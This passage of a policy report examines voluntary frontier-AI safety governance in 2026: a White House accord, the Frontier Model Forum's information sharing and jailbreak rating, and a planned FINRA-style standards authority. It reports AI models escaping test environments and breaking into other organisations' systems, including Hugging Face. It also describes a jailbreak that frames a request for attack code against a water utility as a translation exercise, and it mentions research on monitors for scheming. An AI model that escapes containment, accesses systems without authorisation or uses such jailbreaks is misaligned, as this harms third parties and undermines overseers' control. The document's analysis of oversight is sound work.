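It is also unclear which board counts. Google's parent company is Alphabet, and xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose directors also oversee a rocket business. The companies don't explain what makes a committee independent, either. Zuckerberg, for example, controls most of the votes at Meta and can decide who sits on its board, so even directors who aren't employees may be reluctant to overrule him.

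The checking arrangements are still an advance on those of 2023, when the companies agreed to let independent experts attack their models. Under the accord, an outsider is also supposed to examine whether the company's own safeguards work, which is closer to what the public needs to know. A nonprofit research group could do this work, but it would do so as the company's chosen partner. The four layers give consumer groups, unions and rights groups no way to choose the auditor, question it or see its report.

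On breaches of the accord, Trump told reporters that the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with people who misuse the technology. Duball notes that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to act on a broken safety promise.

### How the layers might have worked in the 2026 incidents

The wording on hacking follows disclosures from three of the six signatories. Mascellino reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and then accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. In the most consequential incident, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which set off the latest push for safety measures and the class action.

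On the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face incident. Executives ignored the concerns, according to Duball's summary of the report. Company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, and the testing lacked appropriate security checks. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, likewise says executives "brushed aside" the warnings. On this account, OpenAI's main failure was not acting on a problem its own staff had noticed.

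Internal controls are the most direct defence against such an incident. An effective block would keep a model inside its test environment, and a good alarm would let staff stop the test quickly if the block failed. But whatever controls OpenAI had at the time were inadequate, and promising robust controls does not guarantee them. Rugaber and colleagues observe that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the accord's measures.

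The companies agreed to monitor models "during training and deployment", which may not cover tests run after training but before deployment. The promise to stop models from hacking has no such limit, so it should apply to a model that is still being tested.

An empowered internal team might have made the biggest difference. Some OpenAI staff had already seen the danger, so the company needed someone with the authority to delay the testing until it was secure. The accord would have provided this authority if "empower" means that the team can stop a test over an executive's objection, but not if it only means that the team can send a warning, which OpenAI's staff could already do and which didn't help. The companies haven't explained which they meant.

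An outside auditor who interviewed engineers and read internal messages in the months before the incident would have had a good chance of catching the problem, because an unanswered warning from staff is easier to find than a flaw that nobody has noticed. An auditor who came once a year and read only documents selected by managers could easily have missed it. The accord lets the company and its auditor decide when audits happen and what the auditor can see.

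A board committee lets warnings reach directors even when executives dismiss them. It would also help in a case like Anthropic's, because directors who had heard about one incident could ask what the company had changed before the next. But the committee receives its reports from the auditors and the teams that run the controls, so an engineer elsewhere in the company would have to persuade one of those groups to pass a warning on. OpenAI set up a safety and security committee of its board in 2024, and the Hugging Face incident still happened. A stronger accord would let any employee report a safety concern directly to the committee and require it to reply.

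The incidents may get worse. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that as models improve, the consequences of such hacking "are only going to get greater".

### What the signatories said, and what has happened since

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to "a constitution" and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". Zuckerberg said the companies wanted to give Americans and their customers confidence that the technology works as intended, and that boards would independently review the auditors' reports, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026).

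The people involved disagreed about how much the accord had settled. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called it a start. Amodei added that the technology has "very real risks" and that the mechanism for addressing them was still under discussion. In Basu's reading, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, treated the matter as largely finished. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The disagreement matters because an agreement without deadlines and publication is weak unless it is only a start and the companies intend to add them later.

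Outside opinion was also mixed. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord a positive step in many ways but said it left other questions unanswered. Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

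The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that pacing its progress sometimes meant "not training a model". It is encouraging that a company went further than the accord's four layers require, but OpenAI made the decision by itself.

The government's role in the accord remains vague. Trump suggested at the signing that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would name someone within days to oversee the agreement. By 4 October he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members. It isn't clear whether this is the committee Trump had in mind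 or whether it will look at the companies' audits.

Anthropic and OpenAI could meet part of the accord through the employee-like access that both promised outside evaluators in September, if those evaluators examine the companies' controls as well as their models. For other steps, the public depends on what the companies choose to announce, and might not be able to tell a company that hired an auditor in October from one that did nothing. Each signatory could fix this, without helping anyone misuse a model, by publishing a short notice that names its auditor, the directors on its committee and the date of its first audit.

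## Industry groups that share safety practices

In the White House accord, six companies agreed to meet regularly and work out best practices. Four of them were already doing so through a nonprofit, the Frontier Model Forum. The other two, Nvidia and xAI, are not members. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after they made their first promises to the Biden administration. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, and the Forum still had only those six members in August 2026.

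### Who belongs to the Forum and who runs it

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists three conditions for joining. A company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, have a track record on safety, and clearly intend to contribute. For membership purposes, a model counts as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a company some way behind the leaders could meet the technical condition. But Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* notes that no startups or smaller companies have joined.

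The Frontier Model Forum is a 501(c)(6), the US tax category for trade associations and chambers of commerce, although it has a policy against lobbying. According to its *Our mission*, members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its executive director, Chris Meserole. Four of the six board members listed in the 2025 annual report worked in policy or external affairs. People in those jobs are well placed to agree on a text with their counterparts at other companies, but they probably don't decide when a model is safe to release.

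Nobody from outside the companies sits on the Frontier Model Forum's board. At the launch, the founders promised an advisory board "drawing from a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" (Frontier Model Forum, *Our purpose*), but the Forum's current account of its governance doesn't mention one. An advisory board would have been the obvious place for civil society to comment on the Forum's priorities.

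The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, less than a third of what CAISI receives. It has three mandates:

- identify best practices for frontier AI safety and security, and support the development of standards
- advance the science of the subject
- help government, academia, civil society and industry share information about it

### Guidance on safety frameworks

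The Seoul commitments required companies to publish safety frameworks but left open how to write a good one. The Forum has tried to fill that gap in much of its published work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists five technical reports issued by February 2026. They cover assessing dangerous capabilities, classifying risks and setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, involving outside assessors, and managing advanced cyber risks. The Forum has also published eighteen shorter issue briefs.

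This guidance is useful to a company writing its first framework and to an outsider who wants to know what the industry considers normal practice, but following it isn't one of the three conditions for membership.

In a March 2025 brief, the Forum proposed sorting the results of biological safety tests into three tiers: those companies should share with the public, those they should share only with trusted experts, and those they should keep private. This is more precise than the Seoul exception for information that would "increase risk", because companies would sort their results instead of withholding the whole report. The proposal reflects what the member firms thought they should disclose, and they have an interest in keeping the public tier small.

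The Forum's newest public product is a method for rating jailbreaks, which are repeatable tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that an assessor scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. A paragraph that anyone can paste into a chatbot to get working attack code would rate much higher than a method that takes an expert a week and produces textbook material.

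Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, compares the method to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for ordinary software flaws. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors rate the same jailbreak similarly. It is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026 and will review them "in consultation with our members".

### The AI Safety Fund

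The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which pays for independent research. The four founding companies set it up in October 2023 with money from Schmidt Sciences, the investor and philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The annual report puts its size at $12 million. In the first round, twelve recipients shared $4 million for work on biological safety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. In the second round, in late 2025, eleven recipients shared more than $5.2 million, an average of a little under half a million dollars each. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names the eleven, chosen from over 100 proposals:

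| Recipient | Subject |
| --- | --- |
| Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without looking inside the model |
| California Institute of Technology | Detecting proteins that mimic biological threats |
| Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| Faculty AI | Automated red-teaming for biological risks |
| FAR.AI | The gap between safety and adversaries in language models |
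| FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI that designs experiments |
| Morgan State University | How people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI |
| Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of human uplift |
| SecureBio | Whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
| University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Cyber risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| University of Toronto | How sanctions regulate groups of AI agents |

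The fund has produced tests that people outside the companies can use. With its support, SecureBio, a research nonprofit, built the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions that measure how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. Nemesys Insights wrote roughly 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats. At the time of the annual report, these were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous.

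The Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it was closing. The Forum, which AI companies govern, then took over and now manages money for people who test those companies' models. A researcher hoping for another grant might hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses the companies. There is no sign that this has happened, but an outside administrator would remove the temptation. This may not matter for long, since the two rounds used most of the money and the Forum intends to spend the rest on narrow, urgent projects.

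### How the information-sharing agreement works

Companies have always been able to tell each other about flaws informally. Before it had an agreement, the Forum helped researchers at rival firms learn about jailbreaks that Anthropic had published and about misuse that OpenAI had described in its threat reports. In March 2025 all six members signed an agreement that let them share unpublished material too. As the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out, it covers three categories:

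1. vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data
2. threats, such as evidence that a particular group is trying to steal or manipulate a model
3. capabilities of concern, such as a model's ability to help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack or act autonomously

The members share information to manage major risks to national security and public safety, a narrower purpose than the word "safety" might suggest. If Company A found that its chatbot encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, the finding would probably fall outside the agreement, although many parents would consider it the most important safety problem a chatbot could have.

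Only member firms can receive the information, and they may use it only for the purposes listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). These include improving safeguards, designing evaluations, detecting misuse and doing safety research. A member may not use a rival's disclosure to improve its own product in other ways or to win the rival's customers. Without that rule, companies would have good reason to withhold information. The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum says it enables members to share information but doesn't require them to.

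In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols in the first year of the agreement. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either a legitimate researcher or an attacker. The report gave no number of disclosures, no example of a flaw and no account of how quickly anyone fixed one. The Forum's later statement that sharing led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" is plausible, but a reader can't tell how many improvements it refers to.

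A hypothetical example illustrates how a disclosure might be shared between companies. A researcher at Company A discovers that its model will write code to break into a water company's control system if the user presents the request as a translation exercise. Company A's security team confirms that the trick works and blocks it. The team suspects that other companies' models have the same weakness, because those models learned to refuse requests in similar ways.

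A lawyer at Company A then checks that the finding counts as a vulnerability under the agreement. She removes customer names and a remark about the next product launch. The company uses the Forum's secure channel to send a description of the trick, twenty sample prompts and a note on what stopped it.

At Company B, engineers try the prompts on their own model, and seven of the twenty work. They train their filter to recognise disguised requests and add the prompts to the tests they run before each release. A week later they rerun all twenty, and none works. Company B has fixed a weakness it might otherwise have learned about from an attacker.

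Company C, a startup outside the Forum, has the same weakness but is not told about it, and neither is the water company. If Company A had decided to keep quiet in the hope that a rival would be embarrassed first, nobody outside Company A would know about that decision.

### Why sharing doesn't replace reporting

In its May 2026 brief, the Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting and incident response, which people often confuse with it. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority, usually because a law requires it, after something specific has gone wrong. Incident response means containing the damage and recovering from it.

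If criminals had used the translation trick before Company B fixed it, all three might have happened at once. Company B's engineers would have responded by closing the criminals' accounts and helping the water company lock them out. Company B might have had to report the attack to a government agency within a set time. It could also have shared the details with other Forum members so they could look for the same criminals. Doing one of these well doesn't make up for neglecting another, because promptly warning five competitors doesn't inform the government.

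The brief recommends keeping sharing separate from reporting, so that a company doesn't trigger a legal duty to report merely by telling its peers about a problem. There is a good argument for this, since engineers will be less candid about a near miss if anything they say could start an investigation. But a narrow duty to report would also benefit the Forum's members. The brief leaves near misses mainly to voluntary channels, and some are serious enough that a regulator should hear about them, such as a model briefly escaping a test environment without doing any damage.

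### Competition law as a limit on cooperation

American antitrust (competition) law restricts agreements between rivals. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others under the "rule of reason", by examining how the agreement affects competition and what justifies it. Telling a rival about a jailbreak is very different from fixing prices, but the conversation can move on to when each company plans to release its next model. A promise by several companies to delay their releases could look like an agreement to restrict supply.

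Company lawyers have therefore been cautious. One example concerns adversarial distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one without permission, copying much of its ability but not its safeguards. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were using the Forum to detect such attempts. Just Security quotes Meserole telling Congress two months later that members had needed "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discuss detection, and hadn't discussed how to counter the copying at all. The copying costs members money as well as creating a danger, so they had a strong incentive to cooperate. They were probably at least as cautious on subjects with less commercial value.

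There is also less legal guidance than before. In late 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general 2000 guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In February 2026 they asked for views on a replacement, including on information sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026).

The same two agencies settled a similar question in 2014, when they declared that antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Congress wrote a similar protection into law in 2015. In July 2026, two senators and two representatives, from both parties, introduced a bill that would do the same for AI security risks and also protect coordinated delays. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before such a delay, and would bear the burden of proving that they had acted in good faith and only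 to address the listed risks. A Just Security article written by people who advised the sponsors argues for the bill.

Calls for a coordinated slowdown have met strong resistance. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive asked that rivals be allowed to slow down together, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while lobbying for regulation. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. According to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration thinks the leading firms want protection from competitors.

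The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust specialists about agreements to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

For an exchange like the one between Companies A and B, guidance would probably be enough, as long as the agencies issued it quickly and companies trusted it. Guidance wouldn't protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims, which is the best argument for legislation. A joint slowdown is a harder case, because an agreement that gives safety teams more time also relieves the companies of pressure to compete.

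### What outsiders receive

The Forum's stated mandate for sharing information has included civil society from the start. Nearly three years after the Forum was founded, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) described two channels: a public website and a private exchange between the companies. Civil society has access to the website but not the exchange. Its members can read the reports, comment on the jailbreak ratings and apply for grants, and some outside experts have joined the Forum's working groups on biological safety, but none of them have a vote.

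The Forum plans to widen the private exchange, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and is exploring how to share with governments. It has mentioned further channels for "relevant stakeholders" but hasn't said whether these include rights groups or research nonprofits. The text of the May 2026 brief includes civil society among those who share information, but its table of participants lists only industry, researchers and government.

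It is sensible to keep a working jailbreak secret until companies have fixed it, and few consumer groups would want the instructions. But SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, already works with material too sensitive to publish, so a vetted nonprofit of that kind could presumably handle a description of a flaw. A consumer group or a union would mainly want to know whether a product that people use had a serious weakness and whether the company had fixed it. Competition law doesn't prevent companies from answering that, since the answer needn't reveal prices, plans or release dates.

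### Three groups with other designs

Other industry groups have chosen different members and different products. (The Partnership on AI, which includes civil society groups, is older than all of them, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a new standards body, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports.)

MLCommons is a nonprofit consortium of companies, universities and others that builds shared tests for AI. Its safety benchmark, AILuminate, measures how often a chatbot responds unsafely to many prompts on subjects such as violent crime and self-harm. It therefore covers some everyday harms outside the Forum's agreement.

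The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project under OASIS Open, a standards organisation. It focuses on protecting AI systems from attackers, for example by checking where a model and its software came from. It publishes its guidance for anyone to use.

The Open Secure AI Alliance is the newest of the three. It launched on 27 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and grew from about two dozen members to more than 120 organisations in just over a week. Members include Nvidia, Cisco, Intel, Visa and BlackRock. On 4 August the alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) guidelines, under which an organisation could confidentially report an AI security incident, misbehaviour by an AI agent or a near miss. The alliance would analyse the report, notify anyone affected and point out recurring failures. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI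 Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) adds that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had not joined by then.

| Group | Members | Main product | What outsiders can see |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large AI developers | Guidance and a private exchange of threats and flaws | The guidance, and general statements about the exchange |
| MLCommons | Companies, universities and others | A graded safety benchmark | Grades, the method and sample prompts |
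| Coalition for Secure AI | Technology and security companies | Security guidance and tools | The published guidance and tools |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | More than 120 organisations, many of them users of AI | Shared security software and the proposed SAFE exchange | The draft rules, open to comment on GitHub, but not the reports themselves |

SAFE would be as confidential as the Forum's exchange but would include a wider group. Hugging Face, which helped lead the drafting, is the kind of organisation the Forum's agreement leaves out: it can be harmed by frontier models but doesn't build them. The invented water company could join the alliance and might get a warning. SAFE's weakness in August was the absence of three of the developers with the most to report.

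### Why outsiders can check a benchmark but not a confidential exchange

A benchmark produces a public claim about a product, and other people can use that claim. For example, Gray Swan, an AI security company, publishes results for each model, together with its method, on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* page. In November 2026 it gave Google's Gemini 4 Neon a score of 5.7% for chemical misuse, meaning that a single attempt to get help with a chemical weapon had a 5.7% chance of success. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 1.4%. A university team that doubted the difference could write its own prompts by the same method, try them on both models and see whether they still succeeded more often on Google's. Google could do the same and object in public.

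The team couldn't repeat the test exactly because Gray Swan keeps its questions private to prevent developers from training their models on them. Publishing every question would make the test easier to repeat, but a model might then score well by memorising the answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) reduces this problem by combining four public evaluations with its own adversarial test, so others can rerun much of its safety index and compare the results.

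Outsiders can't check the Forum's statements about improvements from its exchange by rerunning a test, because the statements don't identify a model, a flaw or a date. Even if an outsider found that Company B's model now resisted the translation trick, she couldn't tell whether Company A's warning was the reason, whether Company B had found the flaw itself, or whether the model had ever been vulnerable.

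A benchmark can't replace the exchange, though, because a newly discovered jailbreak in a public test would reach attackers as quickly as engineers. The Forum could keep the details secret and still report each year how many weaknesses members disclosed, how many recipients found the same weakness in their own models, how long the fixes took and how many fixes were still outstanding. An outside auditor with access to the records could confirm the figures.

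## A private regulator for frontier AI on the model of finance

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would go further than the Frontier Model Forum by setting safety standards for frontier models and accrediting the auditors who check them. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Federal law gives FINRA the power to fine a brokerage or put it out of business, but the AI companies intend to start without such a law.

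### How FINRA works

FINRA is a nonprofit funded by fees from the firms it oversees. It writes rules for brokers, licenses people who work in the business, monitors markets for manipulation and insider trading, and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026).

Brokerages that deal with the public generally have to belong to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), so a firm can't escape a rule it dislikes by leaving. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves FINRA's rules and can rewrite or delete them. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) calls this kind of body a supervised self-regulatory organisation, and notes that Congress has used the same design for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

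Suppose a brokerage steers retired customers into risky investments that pay it high commissions. FINRA's examiners go through the firm's records and find the pattern. FINRA can then fine the firm, suspend it or, for the worst conduct, expel it. An expelled firm can no longer do business with the public, because FINRA membership is required to do so. The firm can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

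FINRA's board has twelve public governors and ten from the industry. Public governors can't have a material business relationship with a member firm, and industry governors must work in the industry or have done so recently. These rules keep brokers in the minority, but they don't require any governor to speak for investors or come from civil society.

Critics think FINRA is too soft on the firms that pay for it. Brad Bennett, its former enforcement chief, has said that its fines are too low and that some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay a few million dollars now and then than to comply properly. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) also reports that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in its first year with the power to give high-risk firms that label. SLCG Economic Consulting counted at least 13 that it thought deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may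 be inclined to find fault, but zero is still surprisingly low. If FINRA can be this lenient despite its legal powers and the public majority on its board, an AI body with neither would have to do more to show that it is strict.

### Hassabis's proposal and the stalled order

The idea gained support in AI after several government interventions in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an order telling agencies to set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government early access to their models (Arnold & Porter, *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Later that month, the administration imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. OpenAI made significant changes at the government's request before releasing its Sol model. Both companies called the government's moves excessive, according to Claims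 Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating without an established procedure. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Companies that had resisted regulation now had a reason to want some, because predictable rules would be easier to work under than sudden orders.

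On 14 July Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body with federal oversight and mostly industry money. It would work in three stages:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks. Any model that scores above a threshold on them counts as frontier, wherever it comes from and whether or not its weights are open.
2. Developers voluntarily share these models up to 30 days before release. The body tests whether they could help with cyberattacks or biological threats, and whether they deceive people or try to get around safeguards.
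3. Once the tests have proved effective, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

The companies would help write the first tests. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so developers couldn't tune a model to pass them. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough.

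He told Axios that independent members should form a majority of the board and that he would like them to include winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Thomas, who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, disagrees about the prize-winners. He thinks board members need judgment and a willingness to confront companies more than scientific eminence, because they would approve rules and settle disputes while the staff designed the tests. This seems right, because the people who raised warnings at OpenAI before the Hugging Face incident understood the technology but couldn't make executives act.

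Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the proposal, Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and even David Sacks, who has generally opposed technology regulation, saw merit in it. But the laboratory heads differed on the model they wanted. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, a government agency that could block releases from the outset. Altman preferred an international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, accepted the practical case for starting with a voluntary scheme but asked for "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory one, according to Kahn.

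Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had meanwhile helped develop a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC. Thomas points out that the SEC has unmatched experience supervising such bodies, but that it lacks the technical expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. He would build the supervisor around CAISI instead.

By late August, the draft executive order had stalled, as The Information first reported in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. According to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, the draft covered a public-private organisation that would supervise the release of AI models.

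Mark Zuckerberg had raised concerns about the regulator in a call with Trump in the week of 17 August. He argued that its appointees should share the president's light-touch approach, but didn't ask Trump to drop the plan, according to The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator plan* (2026). Such appointees could have weakened the regulator almost as much as cancelling it, because a board that dislikes regulation can leave good rules unenforced. In early September the White House was still weighing two options that the industry would run, a FINRA-style body and voluntary ratings like those that Hollywood's trade association gives films, according to The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* (2026).

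### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information reported that the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

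The companies had originally wanted federal oversight. After the draft order stalled, the White House told them to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved, according to 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an account in Chinese of The Information's report. It lists four planned tasks:

- support testing by outside organisations before a company deploys a model
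- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how laboratories should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- accredit independent auditors

Specifying how companies must keep their existing promises would help most with the Seoul commitments, which let each company pick its own danger thresholds. The authority could decide, for example, that a model crosses the biological risk threshold if it helps novices complete a set share of the steps in a named laboratory test. One company could then no longer choose a more lenient threshold than another and still claim to meet the standard.

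Accrediting auditors would address a gap in the White House accord, whose signatories promised to use an independent auditor but did not define the term. The authority could, for instance, bar auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit. But auditors would still depend on AI companies for fees and on a body founded by AI companies for approval, and might fear losing both if they upset one of the founding companies.

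Credit-rating agencies give some reason for this worry. They were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated, which damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, use the comparison to argue that AI companies should not fund the work of defining "safe" or "tested", but that the industry could pay for shared testing tools. The authority's founders could adopt this division without waiting for Congress, although they would need to find a foundation or government willing to pay for the standards.

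Several large questions were undecided in September, including whether the authority should run its own safety and capability tests, as CAISI already does. Some members of the working group doubted that CAISI had enough resources and wanted the authority's tests to supplement its work. Their concern is reasonable, given CAISI's small budget. But if the authority had far more money, its tests could become more important than CAISI's, and the public would then depend on a body created by the companies whose models it tested.

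The companies had also not settled who could join. They expected the first round of assessments to leave out Meta and many developers of open models, but the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. Stan (2026) adds in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody had set out the authority's enforcement powers.

The working group was also considering who would lead the authority. The three companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan was a White House adviser on AI until June 2026 and before that a partner at a venture capital firm. Others under discussion for senior posts included Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state. Possible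 scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not contacted all of these candidates. Well-known people from both parties would help the authority's reputation, but its ability to resist pressure from its founders will depend more on who can dismiss its leaders and cut its budget.

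A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum was sceptical of the effort, telling The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution. The authority's first incident-reporting rule would be a fair test of that scepticism. It would change what companies do if it set a short deadline and required a public record, but would add little to their existing promises if it asked them to report "as appropriate".

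### FINRA and the AI plans compared

| Feature | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal basis | Federal law | Federal oversight | None |
| Funding | Fees from member firms | Mostly the industry | Not reported |
| Membership | Compulsory for brokerages | Open to any developer with a frontier model; voluntary at first | Undecided |
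| Board | 12 public and 10 industry governors | Independent majority, with open-source members | Undecided |
| Who can overrule it | The SEC, then the courts | The federal government, in ways not specified | Nobody outside the industry |
| Checks | Examinations of firms and their records | Model tests up to 30 days before release | Support for outside testing; its own role undecided |
| Strongest sanction | Expulsion from the business | Eventually, exclusion from the US market | Not set out |

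### Which of FINRA's powers need a statute

A private body can do a lot by contract. Sports leagues write rules, inspect clubs, fine them and hear their appeals because the clubs agreed to this when they joined. AI companies could likewise sign a membership agreement requiring them to follow the authority's standards, open their records to its examiners and pay a fine for each late incident report. The agreement could also let the authority accredit auditors and publish its findings. This would require founders who are willing to sign, but no action by Congress.

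Nguyen and colleagues note that outside testers now get access to models at a company's discretion, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. They would instead have each company commit by contract to provide both access and funding for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. A company that reneged would be in breach of contract, a firmer consequence than any of the earlier pledges carries.

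An AI company could quit the authority and keep its models, data centres and customers, whereas a football club that quits its league has nobody to play against. Expulsion would do some harm to the company's reputation and perhaps drive away some cautious clients. The authority would therefore have least power over a company that valued a fast release more than its membership, which is the kind of company it would most need to stop.

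Four things do need the government:

- binding companies that refuse to join
- keeping a model that fails its tests off the market
- giving the authority's rules the force of law
- protecting members from antitrust claims when they coordinate, for example on a slowdown

Congress couldn't simply hand these powers to the companies, either. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body's rules can't take legal effect without government approval, so a statute would also have to name a supervisor.

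Besides satisfying the courts, the supervisor would press the industry to keep writing rules. Thomas argues that a self-regulatory body without a supervisor will serve its members best by writing one set of rules that meets the minimum and then stopping. He would let the supervisor request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate. Companies would rather draft a rule than have one imposed on them, so they would have a reason to keep working. The only such pressure on the planned authority is the fear that another incident might push Congress to act.

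The government could find some middle ground by using laws it already has. Thomas suggests that the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act, which would exempt it from antitrust liability. CAISI could approve the body's testing guidelines, and federal agencies could refuse to buy models that didn't meet them. The purchasing rule would mainly affect companies that want government contracts. All of these steps would need support from the White House, which had let its own draft order stall.

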